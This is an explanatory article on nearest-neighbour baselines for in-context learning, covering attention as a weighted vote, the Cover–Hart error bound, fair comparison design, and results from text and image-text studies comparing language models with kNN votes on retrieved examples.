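# Nearest-neighbour baselines for in-context learning with many examples

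## What a nearest-neighbour baseline measures

A large language model predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on billions of numerical weights, learned from existing text in an earlier stage called pretraining. In-context learning (ICL) means doing a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user supplies, without changing those weights. For example, a prompt might contain forty customer messages, each followed by the department that should answer it, and then a forty-first message without one. The model predicts the missing department, usually more accurately with forty examples than with four.

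A nearest-neighbour classifier is a far simpler method that also improves with more examples. It stores the forty messages, finds the ones most similar to the new message and takes a vote of their labels. It never forms a rule that connects messages with departments. A language model's improvement therefore doesn't by itself show that the model does more with its examples than find the similar ones. To investigate, researchers run both methods on the same data and use the classifier's accuracy as a baseline. However, a model can beat the baseline for reasons unrelated to learning from the prompt, which complicates the comparison.

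### Demonstrations, shots and learning curves

A demonstration is one labelled example, an input together with its answer, in the prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives the usual notation for a prompt with n of them:

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁

Each y is the correct answer to the x beside it, and xₙ₊₁ is the query, the input that still needs an answer. The prompt is plain text, for instance with a tab between each input and its answer and a new line after each pair. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the most probable token counts as its prediction.

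Demonstrations are also called shots. Some papers count shots in total and others count them per class, so "five shots" on a task with 77 classes can mean five demonstrations or 385. All of them have to fit into the context window, the longest text the model can process at once. Early windows had room for a few dozen short demonstrations, while recent ones hold thousands.

A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of labelled examples. Its level is how accurate a method is at a given number of examples, and its slope is how much accuracy improves as examples are added. Both vary with the task. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tests language models on detecting illicit online promotion. Accuracy on the two-class version of the task mostly levels off at around 16 to 32 demonstrations, but on the version with many classes it is still rising at 128. The paper's explanation is that more classes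 mean more boundaries to learn. However, a nearest-neighbour classifier would probably show much the same pattern, because when there are many classes, a small set of demonstrations may contain no close example of the right one. The shape of a single curve is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### The classifier

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) goes back to a 1951 report by the statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges. It first needs a way to measure similarity. For text or images, a separate neural network usually turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, so that similar inputs get similar lists. The classifier then computes the distance from the query to every labelled example, keeps the k closest and gives the query their commonest label:

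ŷ = the label c with the largest Σᵢ 1(yᵢ = c), summed over the k nearest examples

Here 1(yᵢ = c) equals 1 if example i has label c and 0 otherwise. With k = 1, the classifier copies the label of the closest example.

A similarity-weighted vote lets closer examples count for more. If s(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the query x and example i, then

ŷ = the label c with the largest Σᵢ s(x, xᵢ) · 1(yᵢ = c)

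Weighting the neighbours' votes does not always affect accuracy much. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) got nearly identical accuracy with weighted and unweighted votes on six text-classification datasets.

When the labels are numbers, the same idea gives a weighted average. Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed such an estimator in 1964, and in its common form the weight of an example falls off with its squared distance from the query:

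ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how much weight the estimator gives to distant examples. As σ shrinks, all the weight moves to the nearest example, and as σ grows, the estimate approaches the unweighted average of all the labels.

### Attention as a weighted vote

ICL and kNN work in partly similar ways, but comparing them would be worthwhile even if they didn't. Most current language models are transformers, networks whose characteristic operation is attention. To predict the next token, an attention step computes a vector q for the current position, and a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each earlier position i. The dot product q·kᵢ scores how well position i matches. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

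Suppose that each demonstration takes up one position, that its key represents its input and that its value is simply its label. The output is then

ŷ = Σᵢ softmax(q·kᵢ) yᵢ, where softmax(q·kᵢ) = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

With labels coded as +1 and −1, the sign of ŷ gives the winner of a similarity-weighted vote. If q and the keys all have length 1, the match with the 1964 estimator is exact, because ‖q − kᵢ‖² = 2 − 2q·kᵢ and so the distance-based weight is exp(q·kᵢ/σ²) times a constant that cancels out. Multiplying the scores by a larger number has the same effect as choosing a smaller bandwidth.

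Researchers noticed this resemblance years ago. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) introduces attention as a generalisation of the Nadaraya–Watson estimator in which the weights are learned. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built an image classifier on the formula above and pointed out that the formula reduces to kNN when the most distant examples get zero weight and the rest get equal weights.

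Later work examined whether training leads to such a solution. In *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave a single attention layer synthetic prompts of randomly labelled points spread over a sphere, with the label of the closest point as the target. They proved that ordinary training, from a suitable starting point, reduces the error to zero as the attention weights concentrate almost entirely on the nearest point. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to imitate the nearest-neighbour rule on ten-bit strings and measured 100% accuracy.

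An equal vote is harder for attention than a weighted one. Wu and Cao (2026) proved in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* that one attention layer of this type cannot carry out an equal vote of three, five or any larger odd number of neighbours in a single step, provided at least two demonstrations lie outside the vote. Whatever its weights, the layer fails on some prompt, even among prompts where the distances to the query are clearly separated. An equal vote needs the same weight on each of the k nearest examples and none on the next one, whereas softmax weights change smoothly with the score. The layer can carry out the vote if it produces intermediate outputs, selecting one neighbour at a time and masking those already selected. So "attention is kNN" holds for the single nearest neighbour and for the weighted vote, but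 not for kNN in general.

These results show what attention can do in a simplified layer, where each demonstration occupies a single position and the values are the labels. They don't establish what a pretrained language model does, because a real model has many layers, spreads each demonstration over many tokens and uses learned values. Attention can also implement a different algorithm. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) gives weights under which softmax attention performs a step of gradient descent, which fits a classifier by repeated small corrections. One step from a neutral start still gives a similarity-weighted sum of the labels, but several steps do not, because each demonstration's influence then depends on how well the others already account for it.

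*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that ideal statistical inference from a prompt approaches a similarity-weighted average as demonstrations accumulate, and reports that the attention and internal features of real language models match such an average. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that language models' answers often agree with those of kNN. Such agreement makes lookup a serious hypothesis, but other methods would produce many of the same answers.

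### Six demonstrations

A small example shows how looking up the nearest example and inferring a rule can give different answers. The inputs are four-bit strings, and distance is the number of bits in which two strings differ. The query is 1011.

| Demonstration | Label | Bits that differ from 1011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 0 | 1 |
| 1000 | 1 | 2 |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 |
| 1110 | 1 | 2 |
| 0111 | 0 | 2 |
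| 1100 | 1 | 3 |

The nearest neighbour is 0011, so kNN with k = 1 gives 0. Suppose the true rule either copies or inverts a single bit. Of the eight possible rules, only "copy the first bit" fits all six demonstrations, and it gives 1 for the query. No single demonstration is enough to identify this rule. 1000 leaves four candidates, 1101 reduces them to two, and 1110 rules out the other one. Aggregation means inferring a rule or boundary in this way, from many demonstrations together, including ones that are not especially similar to the query.

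The classifier's settings matter a good deal even here. With k = 3, the answer depends on how the program breaks a four-way tie for second place. With k = 5, the classifier gives the right answer, 1, but it would answer 1 for any query, because only two demonstrations have the label 0. The result of a weighted vote depends on how quickly the weight falls with distance. If each differing bit halves a demonstration's weight, label 1 wins by 0.875 to 0.75, but if each cuts it to a third, label 0 wins by about 0.44 to 0.37.

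A model's answer to this one query is also weak evidence of how the model reached it. The first-bit rule gives 1, but so does repeating the most common label. An answer of 0 might come from lookup, or from the rule "0 if the last two bits are both 1", which also fits all six demonstrations and is only slightly more complicated. Distinguishing these explanations takes many queries, such as 0001, where the first-bit rule gives 0 but the most common label is 1. The preference for single-bit rules must come from something other than the demonstrations.

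### How good lookup can be

With enough data, kNN is a strong baseline. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of labelled examples grows without limit, the error of the single-nearest-neighbour rule is at most twice the lowest error any method could achieve.

The argument is short. Some inputs are ambiguous, so suppose that a share p of the cases with a certain input have label 1 and the rest have label 0. The best possible method always gives the commoner label, and it errs on the smaller of the two shares. With unlimited examples the nearest neighbour lies practically on top of the query, so its label is an independent draw with the same odds. The rule errs when the two draws differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.9 the best method errs 10% of the time and the nearest-neighbour rule 18%. Averaging over all inputs, with B for the lowest possible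 error and E for the error of the rule, gives

B ≤ E ≤ 2B(1 − B)

for two classes. For M classes the upper bound is B(2 − MB/(M − 1)). Cover and Hart needed some smoothness conditions. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two short proofs that the two-class inequality holds for every distribution of the data. A larger vote does better still: if k grows with the number of examples, but more slowly, the error of kNN approaches B itself.

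If the input fully determines the label, B is zero, and the nearest-neighbour rule's error also approaches zero as the number of examples grows. A model that only matches kNN given many examples may therefore be close to the best possible result, and any advantage over kNN must appear when examples are limited.

B is the lowest error possible given the embedding, so an embedding that discards relevant information raises B, and a model that reads the original text could then beat the baseline even with unlimited data. The guarantee is also weaker for finite samples. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* derives an upper bound for a specific finite sample, which equals the unlimited-data bound plus an extra term. The number of examples needed to approach the unlimited-data limit depends on the size of the input space. Lookup is perfect for strings of four bits once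 all 16 are in the prompt, but covering every string of 28 bits would take about 268 million examples.

### Making the comparison fair

A nearest-neighbour (kNN) baseline and in-context learning (ICL) should start from the same labelled examples. This is easy to get wrong because "how many examples" can mean either prompt size, the number of demonstrations shown to the model, or pool size, the number of labelled examples from which they were chosen. In random-selection ICL, the experimenter draws the demonstrations at random and usually uses the same set for every query. In retrieval ICL, a search program picks the demonstrations most similar to each query, as kNN would.

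If kNN searches a pool of 10,000 examples while the model gets ten random demonstrations from it, kNN has a thousand times as much data. If the model instead gets the ten most similar demonstrations, the retriever has already found the neighbours, and the model only has to combine their labels. A curve plotted against pool size will then tend to rise simply because a larger pool contains closer matches. A curve plotted against prompt size shows what the model gains from additional, progressively less similar demonstrations. The two curves can differ in slope for the same model on the same data.

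The embedding, the distance measure and k also need to be stated, and the embedding may matter most. Vinyals and colleagues tested recognition of handwritten characters from unfamiliar classes, with five classes to choose from and one labelled drawing of each, so chance accuracy was 20%. Matching on raw pixels reached 41.7%, matching on features from a network trained on other characters reached 80.0%, and matching on features trained specifically for this kind of comparison reached 98.1%. All three methods were given the same kind and number of labelled drawings for each test. A language model that scored 80% on this task would beat the raw-pixel baseline by about 38 percentage points but fall about 18 points short of the strongest baseline.

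Narnoli and Surdeanu's design meets most of these requirements. For each test input, they retrieved the most similar training examples, measured by cosine similarity (based on the angle between two embeddings) with a published text encoder, Sentence-BERT. They then gave the same examples to the language models and the classifiers. Their kNN is therefore a majority vote over all the examples in the prompt, with no further choice of k.

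A slope measured from a single random draw of examples may be mostly noise. *Seeing the Unseen* reports noticeable fluctuations at low numbers of demonstrations for two small Phi-3 models, which it attributes to sensitivity to the choice of examples.

### Three ways to beat the baseline

Even in a fair comparison, the model may beat the kNN baseline because of knowledge from pretraining. A model that has processed millions of film reviews can tell praise from complaint without demonstrations, and needs the prompt only to identify the task as sentiment classification. A kNN classifier relies on the demonstrations for its labels, although its embedding carries some general knowledge of language.

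The model may also beat kNN because it measures similarity better, in which case it could be doing only lookup, with more suitable neighbours. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes that the Nadaraya–Watson estimator takes its weights from geometric distance alone, while attention learns from the labels which differences between inputs should count. Pretraining can also tune how wide the neighbourhood is. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) describes softmax attention as a nearest-neighbour method whose window narrows when the functions in the pretraining tasks change quickly from one input to the next, and which also adjusts to the noise in their labels. One way to test this explanation is to give kNN a better embedding and see how much of the gap closes.

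The remaining possibility is aggregation, which would show that the model learns something from its prompt that a nearest-neighbour classifier does not. There is no sharp boundary between this and the previous explanation. In the six-demonstration example, a classifier that compared only first bits would find four neighbours at distance zero, all with label 1, and answer correctly. The two explanations differ in whether the importance of the first bit was fixed before the prompt or inferred from it. Vinyals and colleagues tested an intermediate version of their network, in which the embedding of each example depends on all the other labelled examples. This made no difference on the handwritten characters and raised accuracy by around two percentage points on a harder set of photographs.

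How high accuracy is and how it changes with prompt size both help to distinguish between these explanations. The table shows accuracies from Narnoli and Surdeanu for kNN and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, by prompt size. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. SemEval-2019 contains social media posts, labelled for offensive language.

| Dataset and method | 1 demonstration | 10 | 20 | 30 |
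|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| SST-2, kNN | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SemEval-2019, GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| SemEval-2019, kNN | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

On SST-2, the model scores far above the nearest-neighbour baseline at every prompt size and gains nothing from 29 further demonstrations. A single labelled sentence can't teach the model what a positive review is, so it must have had the ability already. A curve that is flat but well above the baseline therefore points to knowledge from pretraining. Narnoli and Surdeanu similarly suggest that when the retrieved examples have little bearing on the query, models probably rely on knowledge already in their weights. The inference isn't conclusive, because a score of 0.92 leaves little room for improvement. A run with no demonstrations would test it more directly.

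On SemEval-2019, the model's lead over kNN grows from 19 points to 27 as demonstrations are added, so the added demonstrations help the model more than they help kNN. The model could be aggregating information across demonstrations, or the demonstrations could be showing it where the annotators drew the line for "offensive", which would let it use knowledge it already has.

Breaking the link between inputs and labels is one way to limit the role of prior knowledge. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) runs each model twice at every prompt size, mostly from 1 to 64 demonstrations, once with the correct pairings and once with the labels reassigned to the wrong inputs. Where the task allows, each trial also uses a fresh set of arbitrary symbols, so the model cannot recognise the task by its vocabulary. The drop in accuracy between the two runs measures how much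 the model relies on the pairings. Wrong labels would also lower the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour vote, so a large drop is evidence that the model uses its demonstrations but does little to show whether it looks them up or aggregates them.

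## Giving a model and a vote the same retrieved examples

The most direct way to compare a language model with a nearest-neighbour vote is to find the labelled examples most similar to each query and give both methods the same ones. Narnoli and Surdeanu did this for six text datasets. On some, the model and the vote perform almost equally well, while on others the model is more than 20 percentage points ahead. Two years earlier, an experiment on images had found that models mostly classified no better than a vote, but stronger models have since outperformed a vote.

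### Accuracy on six text datasets

Narnoli and Surdeanu compared kNN with the language models GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. For each query, Sentence-BERT retrieved 1, 10, 20 or 30 texts from the dataset's pool, which ranged from 6,615 to 120,000 texts across datasets.

They also fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the same examples. It learns a weight for each word and label, and gives a new text the label with the highest total weight. It can therefore learn from several examples that a certain word goes with a certain label, which kNN cannot. One example is too little to fit it, so in that case it copied the example's label, as kNN does.

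The task in AG News is to sort news stories into four subjects, and in News Category into ten. In AuTexTification it is to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, in Implicit Prompts whether a text is offensive, and in SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive. SemEval-2019 is named after a competition on offensive language, but Narnoli and Surdeanu list its four labels as positive, negative, neutral and irrelevant, so the task is mostly about sentiment. The table shows accuracy with 1 and with 30 demonstrations.

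| Dataset | kNN | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.88 |
| News Category | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.82 |
| AuTexTification | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.54 → 0.52 |
| Implicit Prompts | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.41 → 0.48 |
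| SST-2 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.80 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| SemEval-2019 | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.63 | 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.56 |

On AG News, the methods start at nearly the same level and have similar slopes. With ten demonstrations, all five score 0.88 or 0.89. The retrieved texts are often so close to the query that there is little left to infer. For a headline about airlines agreeing to cut flights at Chicago's O'Hare airport, nine of the ten neighbours report the same story. Scores on AG News would therefore barely reflect whether a model had worked out general rules about news subjects.

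On SST-2, all three models score far above the vote. Llama improves from 0.80 to 0.92 with demonstrations, while GPT-4o-mini's curve is flat. However, Llama ends at the same level as GPT-4o-mini, so the demonstrations may only have helped it apply an ability it already had.

The vote's low accuracy on SST-2 may also be partly due to the encoder. Copying the label of the single nearest text gives an accuracy of 0.68 on SST-2, where guessing would give about 0.5, and 0.85 on AG News, where guessing would give about 0.25. Sentence-BERT seems much better at grouping texts by subject than by opinion, and two sentences about the same actor can express opposite opinions. A vote based on an encoder trained for sentiment would be a stronger baseline, but Narnoli and Surdeanu tested only one encoder.

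On SemEval-2019, GPT-4o-mini's lead over kNN grows as demonstrations are added. But its lead over logistic regression, which has no pretraining, shrinks from 19 points to 11, because logistic regression gains 24 points from the same examples while GPT-4o-mini gains 16.

Logistic regression makes better use of the retrieved texts than the vote does because it uses their words. The vote uses only their labels, so the thirtieth text counts as much as the first. Logistic regression may have learned which words go with which labels, which would be aggregation. It may also have favoured the retrieved texts that share rare words with the query, which would be lookup with a more precise measure of similarity. The second explanation is plausible because the dataset seems to contain near-copies. Of the ten texts retrieved for one post about a video game, four are rewordings of a single sentence. We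 can't tell from the accuracies alone whether logistic regression or the language models relied on aggregation or lookup. The demonstrations may also have shown the language models what the annotators meant by "irrelevant".

AuTexTification is hard for every method. With 30 demonstrations, the kNN vote reaches an accuracy of 0.59 and GPT-4o-mini reaches 0.55, and the vote has also gained slightly more. But with 1,000 test texts, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so a four-point lead is weak evidence that the vote is better.

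The pool of labelled texts stays fixed as the prompt grows, so these slopes don't measure learning from more labelled data in the usual sense. For kNN, the number of examples is the number of votes, and even "one-example" kNN on AG News searches 120,000 labelled texts. The nearly flat kNN scores after ten demonstrations therefore mean that extra votes don't help, though a larger pool still might. Similarly, a model with a steeper slope than kNN wouldn't necessarily learn faster from newly labelled texts.

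### How often the answers agree

Two methods can have the same accuracy and still answer differently, so Narnoli and Surdeanu also measured how often the model and the classifier chose the same label. Their measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of queries on which the two methods agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall label frequencies but ignored the query. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

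Implicit Prompts shows why the correction matters. With ten demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini and kNN give the same answer to about 93% of the queries, but their kappa is 0.33. Most texts in this dataset are offensive, and two methods that nearly always answer "offensive" will agree on most queries by chance.

On AG News the kappa with ten demonstrations is 0.87, which Narnoli and Surdeanu take as evidence that the model behaves like kNN. But kappa corrects only for label frequencies. It doesn't correct for the fact that two accurate methods agree whenever both are right. Suppose that two classifiers choose among four equally common classes, that each is 88% accurate, and that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels. Both are right on 0.88² = 77.4% of queries. Each gives any particular wrong label 4% of the time, so they make the same mistake on 3 × 0.04² = 0.5%. They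 agree on 77.9% in total, and

κ = (0.779 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.71

These two classifiers have nothing in common except that both are usually right, and yet their kappa is 0.71. For C equally common classes and accuracies a and b, the same assumptions give

pₒ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (C − 1), with pₑ = 1/C

The next table shows this formula's result for kNN and GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations, alongside the kappa that Narnoli and Surdeanu measured over all test queries. Implicit Prompts is left out because its classes are too unequal for the formula.

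| Dataset | Accuracy of kNN and GPT-4o-mini | Kappa with independent errors | Measured kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.88 and 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| News Category | 0.82 and 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | 0.72 and 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SemEval-2019 | 0.46 and 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AuTexTification | 0.59 and 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Accuracy alone explains most of the difference in kappa between the datasets. On AuTexTification, the two methods are almost equally accurate, but both are so close to guessing that they agree hardly more often than chance. The measured kappa for News Category is doubtful, because agreement rates elsewhere in the same paper work out at about 84%, which would put kappa near 0.82 if the ten classes are equally common.

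On AG News, the model and kNN agree more often than their accuracies alone would explain. A kappa of 0.87 implies that they give the same wrong label on at least 2% of the headlines, compared with 0.4% if their errors were independent. The model may be copying the labels of misleading neighbours, as kNN does. But some headlines are ambiguous. A story about a software company's profits could belong under business or technology, and two quite different methods could both pick the wrong one.

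Comparing kNN with the same model without any demonstrations would help to separate these explanations. Narnoli and Surdeanu did run the models without demonstrations, but to test whether the models ignore unhelpful ones. On 50 queries per dataset, they compared each model's answers with no demonstrations to its answers with ten poor ones. For GPT-4o-mini on AG News, the kappa was 0.86. Its answers there seem to depend little on the demonstrations, so its agreement with kNN seems unlikely to come mainly from using them in the same way. On SemEval-2019 the kappa was only 0.13, so even poor demonstrations changed many of the answers.

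A stricter test is possible when all the retrieved texts have the same label, because any vote must then return that label, however it weights the demonstrations. On SST-2, all ten labels match for about 231 of the 872 queries, and GPT-4o-mini gives a different answer on 29 of these. It does so on 16 of 52 such queries on SemEval-2019, but on only about 3 of 494 on AG News. These exceptions show that the model is not purely voting. They are not evidence of aggregation, though, because no rule inferred from ten positive examples would lead to the answer "negative", so the model must have relied on what it already knew.

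Narnoli and Surdeanu also conclude that ICL is closer to kNN than to logistic regression, and suggest that attention therefore works more like kNN than like gradient descent, the usual way to fit a logistic regression. The evidence for this is thin. For GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations and 50 queries per dataset, kappa averages about 0.49 with kNN and 0.48 with logistic regression. On SemEval-2019, where the two classifiers differ most, kappa is 0.30 with kNN and 0.46 with logistic regression, and the other two models also agree more with logistic regression there. Part of that closer agreement must come from logistic regression's higher accuracy. The classifiers also use different information, since kNN uses Sentence-BERT embeddings and logistic regression uses word counts. Narnoli and Surdeanu caution that a more flexible classifier trained by gradient descent might match the models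 better.

### Relevance of the demonstrations

Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the model and kNN agreeing on some datasets but not others to the relevance of the demonstrations, meaning how closely a retrieved text matches the query for the task at hand. A human annotator judged 1,550 retrieved texts per dataset as relevant or not, and a second annotator who checked a small sample mostly agreed. With 20 demonstrations, the first annotator found 70% of the retrieved texts relevant on AG News and 15% on SemEval-2019.

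Datasets with more relevant demonstrations also tend to have a higher kappa between GPT-4o-mini and kNN. The correlation is 0.56 with one demonstration, 0.73 with ten and 0.80 with twenty. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that a model relies on its demonstrations when they are relevant, and so behaves like kNN, but uses knowledge from pretraining when they are not. They conclude that a cheap kNN classifier can replace the language model wherever relevant examples are available.

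That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the correlation gives it only modest support. The correlation is based on six datasets, and with so few points it has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. It falls to about 0.5 for both Llama and Qwen with twenty demonstrations, and it disappears when Qwen itself judges the relevance of the texts.

Another, simpler explanation is that relevance raises kappa by making kNN more accurate. A relevant text usually has the same label as the query, and two accurate methods have a high kappa whether or not they work alike. The agreement that remains after accounting for accuracy follows relevance much less closely. In the table above, measured kappa exceeds the independent-error value by 0.15 on AG News and 0.13 on SemEval-2019, although with ten demonstrations the annotator judged 79% of the AG News texts relevant and only 21% of the SemEval-2019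 texts. Five datasets are too few to conclude much, and the highest possible kappa also differs between them, but the results suggest that relevance may matter mainly because it makes the vote accurate.

Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. They propose keeping the model, the dataset and the number of demonstrations fixed and varying only the quality of the demonstrations. Their comparison with poor demonstrations is a step in this direction. It supports the idea that models fall back on prior knowledge, though more strongly for GPT-4o-mini than for the others. GPT-4o-mini's answers with poor demonstrations match its answers without any at a kappa of 0.60 or more on five of the six datasets. Llama's and Qwen's answers sometimes change much more, with kappas of 0.09 and 0.05 on AuTexTification.

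The practical advice is sound for AG News, where using kNN lowers accuracy by about one point. On News Category, replacing GPT-4o-mini with kNN would lower accuracy by five points, even though the annotator also judged most of the ten retrieved texts relevant there.

### Retrieved images and a vote

Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, had already made this comparison with models that accept images as well as text. They mainly used IDEFICS, an open model with nine billion parameters, and retrieved demonstrations with a method called RICES (retrieval-based in-context example selection). It ranks the training examples by their similarity to the query, using embeddings from CLIP, a network that represents images and texts in the same space. Their baseline, RICES KNN, takes a similarity-weighted vote over the same demonstrations:

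ŷ = the answer R with the largest Σᵢ exp(Sᵢ), summed over the retrieved demonstrations whose answer is R

Sᵢ is the similarity between the query and demonstration i. The exponential weighting is close to an equal vote, because similarities among near neighbours don't vary much. An example with a similarity of 0.9 gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one with 0.7.

The table shows scores with 4 and with 32 demonstrations in total. The first four rows are classification tasks: everyday objects in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, hateful or harmless memes, and film-review sentences turned into images of text. The next three are questions about images, and the last is image captioning. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

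| Dataset | Random-selection ICL | Retrieval ICL | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.7 → 51.2 | 72.2 → 77.2 | 80.3 → 80.8 |
| ImageNet | 18.0 → 25.8 | 73.0 → 76.0 | 78.6 → 78.9 |
| Hateful Memes | 50.6 → 53.8 | 60.5 → 62.6 | 63.0 → 60.2 |
| Rendered SST-2 | 56.4 → 58.7 | 75.8 → 80.2 | 92.3 → 78.4 |
| VQAv2 | 53.3 → 55.9 | 51.7 → 57.0 | 38.0 → 42.3 |
| OK-VQA | 39.5 → 43.7 | 42.5 → 48.8 | 13.9 → 15.4 |
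| VizWiz | 23.6 → 30.7 | 31.8 → 34.9 | 32.7 → 44.4 |
| MS-COCO captions | 93.0 → 104.6 | 84.7 → 110.4 | 57.7 → 61.6 |

On classification, the vote roughly matches or beats the model. Retrieval raises the model's ImageNet accuracy by 50 points or more compared with random selection, but choosing the most common retrieved label scores slightly higher. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues concluded that ICL with retrieved demonstrations is useless for classification, because retrieval already does the classifying.

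The comparison is less one-sided for changes in accuracy as demonstrations are added. Between 4 and 32 demonstrations, the model gains five points on CIFAR-100 while the vote gains half a point. On the rendered film reviews, the vote loses 14 points as less similar examples are added, while the model gains four and ends slightly ahead. So the model handles additional, less similar examples better, but this is an advantage only if the vote has to include all 32. A user free to choose k would stop at four and get 92.3%, which the model never reaches.

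The experimenters gave the model no instructions and no list of classes, which probably exaggerates how much retrieval helps. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so 32 random demonstrations will rarely include the right class, and the model has to guess what kind of name to produce. Retrieved demonstrations usually include the right name.

Changing parts of the prompt confirms that the model's accuracy depends heavily on the labels. With 16 retrieved demonstrations, the model scores 75.7% on CIFAR-100. It still scored 72.1% when the experimenters kept the retrieved labels but swapped the images for random ones, but it scored 2.1% when they kept the images and randomised the labels. With random images, the model can no longer compare the query with the demonstrations, yet it keeps most of its accuracy, so it seems to use the retrieved labels largely as a shortlist of possible answers.

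However, unlike a vote, IDEFICS can give a different answer when the demonstrations are reordered. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues normally put the most similar demonstration last. When they put it first, accuracy on the rendered reviews with 16 demonstrations fell from 82.8% to 67.7%. The model gives extra weight to whatever comes last, which differs from kNN but is little evidence of more sophisticated learning.

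They also tried prompts with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, where a count of labels always ties. With four demonstrations, this lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 61.5%, which fits their claim that the model relies on the majority label. With 32, accuracy stayed at about 80%, so the model must be using something besides the counts. It might be comparing the reviews, but the most similar one still came last in the prompt, so copying the final labels could also explain the result.

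The model mostly does better than the vote at answering questions about images and writing captions, because a vote can only return an answer already given for another image, and a caption for one photograph rarely fits another. On VizWiz, however, the vote is almost ten points ahead with 32 demonstrations. The dataset consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Many are unanswerable, so a frequent stock answer may explain the vote's success.

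The model's lead on the other question datasets doesn't show that it learned from its demonstrations either. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes tasks that make sense only with demonstrations, such as working out an unknown operator from solved examples, from tasks where the query alone determines the answer. Ordinary questions about images are the second kind. A model can answer them without learning from the demonstrations, which makes it harder to measure whether it did.

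### Newer image-text models

Bertini Baldassini and colleagues called for a repetition with more powerful models. The text experiment does not seem to have been repeated with models from 2025 or 2026, but the image experiment has. Whether current image-text models genuinely learn from visual demonstrations is still contested, according to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which cites several studies that attribute the models' gains to copying, matching or majority voting.

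*In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families on photographs of wounds. For each query, CLIP retrieved the ten most similar images, and the paper compared the model's answer with a similarity-weighted vote over the same ten. On the larger dataset, which had ten kinds of wound, a pool of 1,219 images and 250 test images, the vote scored 70.8%.

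| Model | No demonstrations | 10 random | 10 retrieved | Difference from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.8% | 65.2% | 86.8% | +16.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 58.0% | 63.6% | 86.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.4% | 64.0% | 83.6% | +12.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 31.6% | 45.6% | 78.0% | +7.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 28.0% | 32.4% | 70.4% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 12.8% | 19.6% | 32.8% | −38.0 |

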